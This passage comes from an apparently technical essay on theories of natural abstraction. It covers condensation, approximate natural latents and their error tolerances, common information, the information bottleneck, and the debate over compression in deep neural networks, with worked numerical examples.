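With several kinds of drink, the reasoners must also agree on how to sort them. They put two drinks in the same group if their strings share information, directly or through a chain of other drinks. This rule gives only one grouping as long as everyone agrees on what counts as sharing. Wentworth and Lorell say they haven't worked out what happens when two strings share only a little.

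### Condensation without a programming language

Eisenstat's condensation avoids the constant in another way. It measures latents by their entropy under a known probability distribution, so it doesn't require writing programs or choosing a language for them. Renaming a latent's values doesn't change its entropy.

It can also rank representations of the same distribution, which predictions alone can't do. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates this with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One model generates all 36 points from a single block of random numbers. Another uses separate latents for the centres of the groups, the centres of the clusters and the shape they share. Both models can give exactly the same probabilities, but answering a question about one point requires reading the whole block in the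 first model and only the latents that affect that point in the second.

A condensation is perfect if answering each question takes exactly as many bits as the entropy of its answer. Gillen and Chiang explain that this is possible only if each latent can be worked out from any single observation it contributes to. The three bits don't meet this condition because *A*, *B* and *C* are pairwise independent, so no information can be recovered both from *A* alone and from *B* alone.

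If a learner stores the three bits separately, every question about one or two of them takes the minimum number of bits, but a question about all three takes 3 bits when 2 would be enough. If the learner stores only *A* and *B* and marks both as relevant to *C*, the question about all three takes 2 bits, but a question about *C* alone takes 2 bits instead of 1. Each option uses 1 extra bit on one question, and deriving *A* or *B* instead of *C* only changes which question that is. Condensation therefore scores these options equally unless someone decides that some questions matter more than others. Kirchner's experiments required a similar choice, because the total score depended on how much weight each question received.

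A measure that counts only entropy ignores the complexity of the rule that rebuilds the observations from the latents. Measuring program length instead takes the rule into account, but the designer must then choose a description language again and make several smaller decisions. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a version with one main program and a list of strings that it can look up. The designer has to specify how the lookup works and where the bits that store each string's length are counted. Otherwise a model can contain information that the measure misses, for instance by adding a bit to certain strings so that their positions in the list encode a message.

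Even with those rules, the version fails on a simple example. Suppose the data are a thousand random bits, each with a 70% chance of being 1. The best code takes about 881 bits on average. The natural representation has one string for the 70% and another for each random bit, but no string can be shorter than 1 bit, so this representation takes more than a thousand bits. The score therefore favours leaving out the 70% or lumping the bits into groups, and neither is the structure a person would want. The failure comes from the minimum string length, not from the world or the learner. A better version, which the post credits to Eisenstat, lets the main program assign probabilities to the other strings and counts fewer bits for the likelier ones.

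### Writing down a usable language

A researcher who wants to test a simplicity theory therefore needs to specify a good deal more than "the shortest description".

The specification begins with a grammar, which lists the basic symbols, the length of each in bits and how they may combine. Suppose every symbol takes 3 bits. If the grammar has a symbol for xor, the rule for *C* takes three symbols ("xor *A* *B*"), or 9 bits. If it has only "and", "or" and "not", the rule becomes "*A* or *B*, and not both", which takes eight symbols, or 24 bits. Using the rule saves 1 bit per observation, so it starts to shorten the total description after 9 observations in the first grammar and after 24 in the second. A small grammar also makes it possible to search every description up to a certain length, which avoids the problem that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If the search isn't exhaustive,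 the researcher should name the candidate descriptions in advance, because a better search might later find a shorter one and reverse the ranking.

Most worlds also involve real numbers, such as the 10% share of stray words. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so the language needs a way to write it in finitely many bits. A code for simple fractions gives 1/10 a short description. In binary, the digits of 1/10 never end, while 1/8 takes only three places. A theory that uses binary digits might therefore appear to favour worlds with a stray-word rate of 12.5% only because 1/8 is shorter to write.

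The number of digits also matters. With three binary places, the nearest value to 10% is 12.5%. In a description that states the topic, this error wastes about 0.0044 bits per word. Ten places take 7 more bits but make the waste negligible. The rough value is better for a thousand words, where it wastes only 4.4 bits, but not for a hundred thousand, where it wastes about 440. A common convention is to give each parameter a number of bits equal to half the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 5 bits for a thousand words and 8 for a hundred thousand. The precision of the observations matters less, because each extra decimal place in a point's coordinate adds about 3.3 bits to every description and leaves the comparison unchanged. Extra digits for the centre of a cluster lengthen only the descriptions that use that centre.

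Finally, the researcher needs a margin, the smallest difference in bits that counts as a prediction. If one description takes 405 bits and another 412, a modest change to the grammar could easily reverse the order. With a margin of 50 bits, the theory makes no prediction here, so the researcher can't claim a success whichever description the network uses. The margin should be at least as large as the differences between the languages the researcher would have accepted, which the researcher can measure on worlds not used in the test. A very large margin is safe but leaves the theory few predictions. For the three fair bits, a grammar that treats the names alike gives a difference of zero, so the theory doesn't predict which bit a network will derive, whatever the margin. With the biased *A*, the difference grows by 0.53 bits per observation and passes 50 bits after about 95 observations.

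## The error tolerance of approximate natural latents

The two errors in the theory of natural latents depend only on the probabilities in the world, so the theory doesn't need a grammar. But someone still has to decide how large the errors may be. In a given world, some tolerances allow no latent, while others allow one that contains no information. We can calculate these limits exactly in a few simple worlds.

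### A mediator determines a redundant latent

Let *X* and *Y* be two parts of a world and Λ a latent. Write H(Λ | *X*) for the entropy left in Λ once someone knows *X*, and I(*X*;*Y* | Λ) for the mutual information left between *X* and *Y* once someone knows Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ an approximate natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: I(*X*;*Y* | Λ) is at most ε_med.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | *X*) and H(Λ | *Y*) are both at most ε_red.

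Their central theorem is about two latents that each meet only one condition. If Λ meets the mediation condition and Λ′ meets the redundancy condition, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In other words, someone who knows the mediator Λ can work out the redundant latent Λ′ to within that many bits. Suppose you know Λ and then look at *X*. You now know all but at most ε_red bits of Λ′. All but ε_red bits of Λ′ are also in *Y*, and to someone who knows Λ, *X* reveals at most ε_med bits about *Y*, so looking at *X* added at most ε_med + ε_red bits about Λ′. Adding the ε_red bits you still don't know gives the bound above.

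The theorem also explains why only natural latents are guaranteed to translate between agents. *X* is itself a mediator, because *X* and *Y* are independent given *X*, and *Y* is a mediator for the same reason. Another agent might use either one as its latent. A latent that is a function of every mediator must therefore be a function of *X* alone and of *Y* alone, which is the redundancy condition.

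Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant because the second batch sometimes has a different median. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. This is about what one would expect, since 1,000 flips reveal the bias to within roughly 0.03, and the medians are only likely to differ if the bias is that close to one half. That range covers about 6% of the possible biases, and within it up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the median can remain.

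The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. The true figure is at most half of that, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero.

If both errors can be as large as a single tolerance ε, the theorem's bound on uncertainty is 3ε. This limits how large ε can usefully be. The topic in the toy world has an entropy of 1 bit, so uncertainty about it can't exceed 1 bit, and the theorem guarantees nothing once ε reaches a third of a bit. A researcher can still call the topic natural at a tolerance of 0.5 bits, but the theorem then gives no reason to expect another learner to share it.

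### Why the tolerance can't be zero

Setting the tolerance to zero would remove the free parameter, but almost no world has an exact natural latent. Information theorists discovered this in the 1970s, when they studied the two conditions separately as definitions of what two variables have in common.

Peter Gács and János Körner asked in 1973 for the variable with the highest entropy that can be computed with certainty from *X* alone and from *Y* alone. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, illustrate this with two traffic-monitoring systems from different manufacturers. One system uses the label "car" where the other uses "sedan" or "SUV". Either system's label shows that the object is a light vehicle, but only the second system's label distinguishes a sedan from an SUV. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the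 finest labelling on which the two systems always agree.

Two years later, Aaron Wyner asked how little information a latent can carry about *X* and *Y* while still explaining all the dependence between them. The mutual information is at least the Gács–Körner quantity and at most Wyner's minimum. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

A little noise is enough to separate them. Let *X* be a fair bit and let *Y* be a copy of it, except that some share of the time a fresh coin flip replaces the copy:

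| Share replaced | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.942 bits |

With 1% noise, the two bits still share almost all their information, but they no longer have any informative label in common. Suppose a label can be computed from either bit alone, and it is "red" when *X* is 0. *Y* can be 0 or 1 when *X* is 0, so both values of *Y* must give "red". Both values of *Y* can also occur when *X* is 1, so the label must be "red" then too, which means it contains no information.

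Karakasis and Saad note that the Gács–Körner quantity is zero for most distributions of practical interest, including every pair of jointly Gaussian variables, unless one exactly determines the other. They also describe how Salamatian and colleagues addressed this by introducing an error tolerance, δ, which is the maximum uncertainty in bits about the label for someone who sees only the other variable.

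### The smallest errors that two parts allow

The two errors are linked, and the link is simplest if we count redundancy a little differently. Instead of all the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing *X*, count only the part that *Y* would remove, I(Λ;*Y* | *X*). Call this *R_X*, call the same quantity with the parts swapped *R_Y*, and call the mediation error *M*. Two ways of adding up information are all we need:

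- What both parts reveal about Λ is what *Y* reveals plus what *X* adds: I(*X*,*Y*;Λ) = I(*Y*;Λ) + *R_Y*.
- What *X* and Λ together reveal about *Y* is the same whichever comes first: I(*X*;*Y*) + *R_X* = I(*Y*;Λ) + *M*.

Solving for the two redundancy errors and adding them makes I(*Y*;Λ) cancel:

*R_X* + *R_Y* = I(*X*,*Y*;Λ) − I(*X*;*Y*) + *M*.

This sum rule holds for any two parts and any latent, so for a given mediation error, the latent with the least total redundancy error is the one that carries the least information about the parts. Finding that latent is Wyner's problem, relaxed to allow some dependence between the parts that the latent doesn't explain.

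Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, solved that problem for jointly Gaussian variables, the ones that follow a joint bell curve. Let the correlation between *X* and *Y* be ρ, which we can take to be positive, and let *r* be the correlation that remains once someone knows the latent. Then:

- The mutual information is ½ log₂[1/(1 − ρ²)].
- The mediation error is ½ log₂[1/(1 − *r*²)].
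- By Sula and Gastpar's formula, the latent must carry at least ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)(1 − *r*) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + *r*))].

Putting these into the sum rule cancels every factor with a minus sign and leaves log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + *r*)] for the two parts together. The larger of the two redundancy errors is therefore at least

½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + *r*)].

A single Gaussian latent reaches this limit for both parts at once. It contributes equally to *X* and *Y*. Each also has its own noise, and the two noises have correlation *r*.

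At ρ = 0.8 the parts share 0.74 bits. A latent that explains all of this has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits per part. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained lowers this minimum to 0.26 bits, a much larger reduction than later allowances of the same size give.

Oddly, a complete explanation becomes less redundant as the parts become more alike. With *r* = 0, the error rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but drops to zero at exactly 1, where either part can serve as the latent. The half bit makes sense if we think of *X* and *Y* as two equally precise measurements of a hidden quantity. Adding the second measurement halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however precise the measurements are.

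### What a tolerance of 0.1 bits allows

A single tolerance for both errors is easiest to meet where the errors are equal, at *r* = ρ/(1 + ρ). No latent can meet a tolerance smaller than the error at that point, which is about 0.16 bits at ρ = 0.8 and approaches 0.21 bits as ρ nears 1.

Suppose a researcher chooses a tolerance of 0.1 bits. If ρ is below about 0.36, the parts share less than 0.1 bits, so even a constant latent passes. Between about 0.36 and 0.56, some informative latent passes. Above 0.56, no latent passes, however much the parts have in common. If the researcher chooses 0.21 bits instead, every pair has a natural latent. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.21 bits therefore changes the verdict from "almost never" to "always", so a seemingly minor choice can determine the result.

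The researcher could also set the tolerance as a share of the information that the parts have in common:

| Correlation | Shared information | Floor | Floor as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.068 bits | 0.039 bits | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.208 bits | 0.085 bits | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.737 bits | 0.159 bits | 22% |
| 0.99 | 2.826 bits | 0.205 bits | 7% |

Setting the tolerance as a fraction of the shared information, rather than in bits, reverses which pairs have a natural latent. At a tolerance of 0.1 bits, only pairs with a correlation below 0.56 have one, whereas at 10% of the shared information, only pairs with a correlation above about 0.97 do. Two researchers who both write "a tolerance of 0.1" could therefore make opposite predictions about which worlds will give learners a shared concept.

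The relative version seems better for comparing worlds. A latent with no information never passes it, because it leaves 100% of the dependence unexplained, and worlds with strongly related parts aren't penalised for having more dependence to explain. The absolute version fits the theorem better, since the theorem's guarantee is in bits.

Outside the Gaussian case, the floor is harder to find. According to *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020), there was no explicit formula for the relaxed version of Wyner's problem for most distributions, not even for a fair bit and a noisy copy of it. The sum rule still applies, so a researcher can search for the best latent numerically, but the search may miss it.

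### Parts that share several features

Two parts of the world mostly have more than one thing in common. Two photographs of a room might share its lighting, its furniture and the position of a cat, each to a different degree. If the parts are Gaussian vectors, a change of coordinates splits them into pairs of coordinates, called modes. Each mode has its own correlation and is independent of the others.

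Sula and Gastpar worked out how the best latent divides a fixed mediation budget, the total dependence it may leave unexplained, among the modes. This latent reduces every strong mode to the same level of remaining correlation and leaves out modes whose correlation is already below that level.

Take three modes with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which share 1.20, 0.32 and 0.07 bits. With a small budget, the latent includes all three. As the budget grows, the waterline rises:

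- At a budget of 0.20 bits the waterline reaches 0.3. Each mode then has 0.07 bits unexplained, and the weakest drops out.
- At 0.71 bits it reaches 0.6, and the middle mode drops out. The weakest mode accounts for 0.07 bits of the budget and the other two for 0.32 each.
- At 1.59 bits the budget covers all the dependence, and the latent is empty.

So the theory predicts that a concept loses whole dimensions one at a time as the tolerance loosens, which can be compared with the predictions of rival theories. The number of dimensions changes in steps, but the information in each one decreases gradually. At a budget of 0.70 bits, just before the middle mode disappears, the latent contains only 0.01 bits of information about that mode. An experimenter would need a very sensitive measurement to locate the step accurately.

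Extra modes also raise the floor. The smallest balanced error for these three together is about 0.32 bits, so a tolerance of 0.21 bits, which was enough for every single pair, is now too small. Ten modes with a correlation of 0.8 have a floor of 1.6 bits. An absolute tolerance therefore gets harder to meet as the parts share more information, but the floor for the ten modes is 22% of the shared information, the same as for one.

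### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The two ways of counting redundancy belong to two definitions of a natural latent. The deterministic definition uses H(Λ | *X*), all the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part, *X*. The stochastic definition uses I(Λ;*Y* | *X*), the amount of that uncertainty that seeing the other part, *Y*, would remove, which is never larger than H(Λ | *X*).

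In the toy world with 10% stray words, one word leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the topic. A second word removes 0.21 bits of that on average. At a tolerance of 0.3 bits, the topic is therefore a natural latent by the stochastic definition but not by the deterministic one.

The Gaussian results above all use the stochastic definition. A Gaussian latent has infinitely many digits, and no noisy part can determine them all, so its deterministic error is infinite unless the latent is rounded.

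The stochastic definition has its own flaw, since it doesn't penalize padding. Adding an unrelated coin flip to a latent leaves its stochastic errors unchanged but adds 1 bit to its deterministic redundancy error. Two agents could then have equally natural latents that differ in their padding. Wentworth and Lorell switched to the deterministic definition in 2025 because the stochastic one had required an "ugly and confusing caveat" in an earlier version of their paper. They also believed they had proved that the switch had little downside. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they argued that whenever a stochastic latent exists with errors of ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of about 9ε.

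Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through that proof in the hope of improving the bound, and found a fatal flaw. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples until the error in one step was unbounded. The theorem about mediators and redundant latents was unaffected, because its proof doesn't use this result.

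In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof of the claim, written with the help of AI models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. It shows that for any two parts with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most a fixed multiple of the best stochastic latent's. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and other contributors soon reduced it to 96.

This settles the question in principle, but the bound is too loose to help anyone choose a tolerance. If a stochastic latent has total errors of 0.1 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 9.6 bits, which is more information than most synthetic worlds contain. The true multiple is probably far smaller than 96. In their numerical searches over small distributions, Harwood and Gillen found no reliable case worse than about 1.82, and a later result shows that the true multiple is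 at least 1.948. If it is near 2, the deterministic latent's errors would be at most about 0.2 bits.

The theorem also limits only the sum of the errors, so it doesn't apply when a researcher sets separate tolerances for mediation and redundancy. Let *Y* be a copy of a fair bit *X* that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent that reveals *X* with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.48 bits and a redundancy error of at most 0.05 bits. No deterministic latent keeps both errors that low. One that is always blank has a mediation error of 0.53 bits, and any other has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.47 bits.

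A loose tolerance makes the deterministic definition trivial too. Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two simple latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error but leaves all of I(*X*;*Y*) unexplained. A copy of *X* explains all of I(*X*;*Y*) but has a redundancy error of H(*X* | *Y*). These two errors add up to the entropy of *X*, so if *X* is a yes-or-no variable, one of them is at most half a bit. At a tolerance of 0.5 bits, every such pair therefore has a natural latent, and finding one does not distinguish one pair from another. Testing whether a particular planted latent passes is still informative.

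### How to group the observations

A tolerance also means little until someone has said what the parts are. Consider 1,000 flips of Carol's coin, with the bias as the latent. The flips reveal about 4.4 bits about the bias in total, and the redundancy error, by the stochastic definition, depends on how we divide them:

| What must be enough to recover the bias | Redundancy error |
|---|---|
| Any single flip | 4.1 bits |
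| Either half of the flips | 0.5 bits |
| Any 999 of the flips | 0.0007 bits |

The coin, the flips and the latent are the same in every row. A researcher with a tolerance of 0.1 bits would call the bias natural only in the last row, and one with a tolerance of 1 bit would call it natural in the last two.

The last row uses a weaker condition than the others because it requires only that the latent be recoverable when one observation is missing, not from each observation alone. Grouping observations into a few large parts tightens the proven error bounds, as with the thousand die rolls, but it doesn't always reduce the error itself to zero. Two halves of 5,000 flips would also give an error of about half a bit, because adding either half to the other still doubles the data. The median avoids this error because it is much coarser than the bias, which makes it a good natural latent.

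In a synthetic world, the natural choice is the division the experimenter used to build it. But a learner may divide the data differently. A researcher who tries several groupings and reports the best one also effectively loosens the tolerance.

### Tiny mixtures

All of this assumes that the two agents agree exactly on the probabilities of what they observe. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, considers agents who agree only approximately and presents a counterexample to its authors' hopes for the theory.

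Suppose a channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. It either works, so that the output equals the input, or is broken, so that the output is random and unrelated to the input. One agent assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and the other assigns that probability to it working. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the million bits of output.

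For the first agent, the input is a natural latent, because it can be read off from either end. For the second agent, the empty latent is natural, because the two ends are almost certainly unrelated. Each latent has errors of about a billionth of a bit under its own agent's probabilities, so even an extremely strict tolerance allows both the million-bit latent and the empty one.

The post suggests three possible fixes. One is to replace KL divergence with a stricter measure of how close two distributions are, although the authors wanted to keep it because it connects the theory to thermodynamics. Another is to assume a single true distribution and require both agents' latents to be natural under it. The third is to require a particular kind of latent, made by drawing a fresh value for each part given all the others. In the example, the two agents' latents of this kind still differ by a million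 bits in how much information they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the channel. In July 2024 the authors added a proof that this works in general, with a bound they called "mediocre" that gets worse as the number of parts grows.

Some commenters doubted that there was anything to fix. One suggested that a short paper with a decisive experiment between two theories of how to predict brain activity might take very few bits to read and still rightly change which concepts a neuroscientist uses. Another expected sudden changes of this kind but hoped they would be rare. A third suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses about the channel separate, with a latent for each, instead of looking for one latent for the mixture. Another worry was that if agents who nearly agree can have such different latents,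 natural latents won't determine which concept a person means. The reply was that the two agents in the example do believe in very different worlds, and that people and language models probably don't differ in that way.

I find the reply persuasive for this example, since a divergence of 50 bits per observation would be obvious in any trained network. But it is harder to dismiss a variation in which the channel works at random, once in every 10,000 uses, and the learner still gives this a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The true probabilities then diverge from the learner's by only about 0.0035 bits per use, so the learner's predictions look almost perfect. Under the true probabilities, the two ends share about 100 bits on average, and a latent that records the message when it gets through is natural with errors below 0.002 bits, whereas under the learner's probabilities the empty latent is natural.

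The gap is possible only because a rare event carries a million bits. If each part of a synthetic world holds only two bits, an event that happens once in 10,000 observations can hardly change the errors. An experimenter who keeps the parts small can therefore calculate the natural latents from the planted probabilities and expect a well-trained network's own probabilities to give nearly the same errors.

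## The noise level of theories based on sufficient information

The noise level in theories based on sufficient information has the same role as the tolerance for natural latents. It determines how much of a system still affects the target, and therefore how much a learner should keep.

### Minimal sufficient statistics

A summary S(*X*) of some data *X* is sufficient for a target *Y* if I(S(*X*);*Y*) = I(*X*;*Y*). The full data always meet this condition, so the interesting case is the *minimal sufficient statistic*, the coarsest summary that does, which can be computed from any other sufficient summary. Two possible states of the data belong to the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for the target, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the label of the group.

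In the toy world with 10% stray words, a learner has seen five words and wants to predict the sixth. Each animal word multiplies the odds that the topic is animals by nine, and each tool word divides them by nine. The learner therefore needs only the number of animal words, and can forget their order and which animals they were. That number ranges from zero to five, so the 1,024 possible sequences fall into six groups.

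### What survives at a distance

In Wentworth's version of the theory, the target is anything far away in space or time. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the world to the game of telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line. Each whisper can lose information about the original message but can't add any. Since the amount of information can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off, after which each step passes on nearly everything that is left. Wentworth proved that a step loses nothing only if some quantity, equal on both sides of the step, carries all the remaining information about the original message. In a closed box of gas, the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same while collisions scramble everything else, so a forecast for the distant future can use only these three quantities.

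The quantity may also become constant gradually. Suppose someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, each with an independent error of about 1 millimetre, throws the original away, and keeps copying each new string twice in the same way. The individual strings get less accurate with each generation. But each generation also has twice as many strings, so the new errors cancel better in the average length. After any number of generations, the average still gives the original length to within about 1 millimetre.

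The theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. In a deterministic, reversible world, two different states never lead to the same later state. Classical mechanics and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics both describe such a world. If the target is the whole later state, the minimal sufficient statistic can't group any two states together, so it is the full description of the world. A coarser target, such as the later energy of a gas, would give a shorter summary, but choosing the target would then determine the answer. To get a shorter summary without choosing a coarser target, the theory has to add noise somewhere.

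### Two bits at three noise levels

Let *C* and *F* be independent fair bits, each +1 or −1, and let the target be *C* + 0.1*F* + noise. The noise follows a bell curve around zero, and the noise level σ is its standard deviation. With no noise, the target is always −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 or 1.1, so it determines both bits.

To find how much the target reveals about *F*, suppose that someone already knows *C* and subtracts it. This leaves +0.1 or −0.1, plus noise. The information in such a reading depends only on *a*, the size of the signal divided by the noise level:

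I(*a*) = 1 − E[log₂(1 + e^(−2*a*(*a* + *Z*)))].

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable and E is the average over its values. The ratio is 0.1/σ for *F* and, by the same reasoning, 1/σ for *C*.

| Noise level | Information about *C* | Information about *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.998 bits | 0.076 bits |
| 3 | 0.076 bits | 0.0008 bits |

Two researchers who agree on the theory, the system and the target can therefore disagree about whether a learner will use both bits, only *C*, or neither.

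The table also shows that noise alone never removes a feature completely. Even at a noise level of 3, the four combinations of *C* and *F* give the target four slightly different distributions. The exact minimal sufficient statistic is therefore still the pair (*C*, *F*), even though *F* provides less than a thousandth of a bit about the target. To predict that a learner will ignore *F*, the theory also needs a threshold for how much information a feature must provide. With a threshold of half a bit, *F* drops out at a noise level of about 0.1 and *C* at about 1.

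### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, puts a price on information. It looks for a summary *T* of the data *X*, possibly a random one, that minimises

I(*X*;*T*) − β I(*T*;*Y*).

The first term is the number of bits that *T* stores about the data, and the second rewards the bits that *T* provides about the target. Storing more is worthwhile as long as each extra bit provides at least 1/β bits about the target. If β is 1 or less, the best summary is empty, because *T* can't contain more information about the target than about the data. As β grows without limit, *T* approaches a sufficient summary.

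For jointly Gaussian variables there is an exact solution. As in the last section, a change of coordinates splits the data and the target into independent modes, each with its own correlation ρ. The first small amount of information stored about a mode brings ρ² bits about the target per bit, and later amounts bring less. A mode therefore enters the summary when ρ² exceeds 1/β, that is, when β exceeds 1/ρ². From then on, the summary stores

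½ log₂[(β − 1)ρ² / (1 − ρ²)]

bits about it. Modes with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 enter at β = 1.23, 2.78 and 11.1. At β = 5, the summary stores 2.05 bits about the first, 0.58 about the second and nothing about the third.

The parameter β acts as a noise level because the best summary is a noisy copy of the data. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, write the solution this way, with a separate amount of noise for each component. If we scale a mode of the data to a variance of 1, the variance of the noise that the best summary adds to it is

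(1 − ρ²) / (βρ² − 1).

The noise level is infinite at the threshold and shrinks towards zero as β grows. At β = 5 it is 0.06 for the strongest of the three modes and 0.8 for the middle one.

The noise in the summary and the noise in the target are different, but a researcher can trade one for the other. When the target is a feature plus independent noise, ρ²/(1 − ρ²) is the variance of the feature divided by the variance of the noise. The formula for the stored bits multiplies this ratio by β − 1, so making the standard deviation of the target's noise ten times smaller has the same effect as making β − 1 a hundred times larger.

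For example, if we replace *C* and *F* with Gaussian features of the same sizes, and give each its own reading with a noise level of 0.3, the larger feature enters at β = 1.09 and the smaller at β = 10. A researcher who picks β = 5 predicts that the learner will keep only the larger feature, and one who picks β = 20 predicts that it will keep both. Researchers therefore need to fix β as well as the noise in the target.

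Galstyan and colleagues apply the method to a mass on a spring pushed by random forces. The summary encodes the mass's current position and velocity to predict their future values, and the best encoding also depends on how far ahead the prediction is.

### The dispute over compression in deep networks

A well-known dispute about deep learning depended on a choice of noise level. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to label each of 4,096 twelve-bit patterns yes or no. The label depended only on properties that don't change when the pattern is rotated. The patterns fell into 64 groups under rotation, and these groups formed a minimal sufficient statistic, so the ideal summary was known.

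The networks used the tanh activation function, which keeps each neuron's output between −1 and 1. To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points. For the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Then, over thousands more passes, they lost information about the input.

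Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that deep networks learn approximate minimal sufficient statistics. They attributed the second phase of training, compression, to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual training method, and it estimates each step from a small sample of the data. They also believed that compression was largely why the networks didn't overfit.

But the networks contained no noise. Tanh is strictly increasing, so two different inputs almost always produce slightly different activity, even in a layer with only a few neurons. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true information about the input therefore stays constant throughout training. Here it is 12 bits, enough to identify one of 4,096 patterns, and for continuous inputs it is infinite. The measured changes came from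 the bins. Each bin was 0.067 wide, which blurs a neuron's output about as much as noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

#### Changing the activation function and the bins

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used 100 equal bins between the lowest and highest activity in training, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training and never compressed.

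A model with one hidden neuron explains the difference. The neuron multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies tanh. When the weight is small, all the outputs are near zero and fall into a few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so two bins hold almost all of them and the information falls to about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh neuron passes through these stages in order. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps rising.

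Saxe and colleagues also kept the tanh network and changed only the bins:

| How the measurement divides a neuron's output | Compression in the same tanh network |
|---|---|
| 30 equal bins from −1 to 1 | Yes |
| Bins equally spaced in the neuron's input, so narrower near −1 and 1 | Not in most layers |
| Full machine precision | Only in the smallest layers, near the end of training |

At machine precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits. The network never uses the bins, so its operation gives no reason to prefer one row of this table over another.

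When the noise level is fixed, networks that compute the same function can still differ in how much information their hidden neurons have about the input. Saxe and colleagues describe a linear network with one hidden neuron, which multiplies the input by one weight and then by another. Dividing the first weight by ten and multiplying the second by ten leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the input has a variance of 1, the first weight is 1, and measuring the hidden neuron adds noise with a variance of 1. The hidden neuron has 0.5 bits of information about the input before the change and 0.007 bits after.

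They also found problems with the other two claims. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each training step used all the data, which removes the randomness. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed while overfitting.

One of their experiments is more encouraging for theories of abstraction. They trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, again adding noise for the measurement. The hidden layer's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. A network may therefore drop irrelevant detail even when a measure of total information shows no compression.

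#### Putting the noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made noise part of the network by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with the earlier experiments, which used binning or noise only for measurement. In a noisy network, the information about the input is finite and can actually change.

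With a noise level of 0.005, the tanh network from the original experiment compressed. In the fifth layer, the information rose until about the 28th pass through the data and began to fall around the 80th. It fell because the network moved inputs with the same label closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. When Goldfeld and colleagues used a training penalty that kept the neurons away from the ends of their range, the clusters did not form and the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed.

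Even with this more careful method, whether clustering appeared as compression depended on the noise level. With much stronger noise, the inputs still formed clusters, but there was very little compression. Strong noise makes inputs with the same label hard to tell apart from the start, so moving them closer together loses hardly any more information. The main remaining effect is that the clusters move apart, which raises the information.

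#### Where the dispute stands

Later work has made the contrast between tanh and ReLU less clear. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adapt to a network's activity and found that compression did not require an activation function that flattens out. The amount of compression varied widely between activation functions and between random starting points, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

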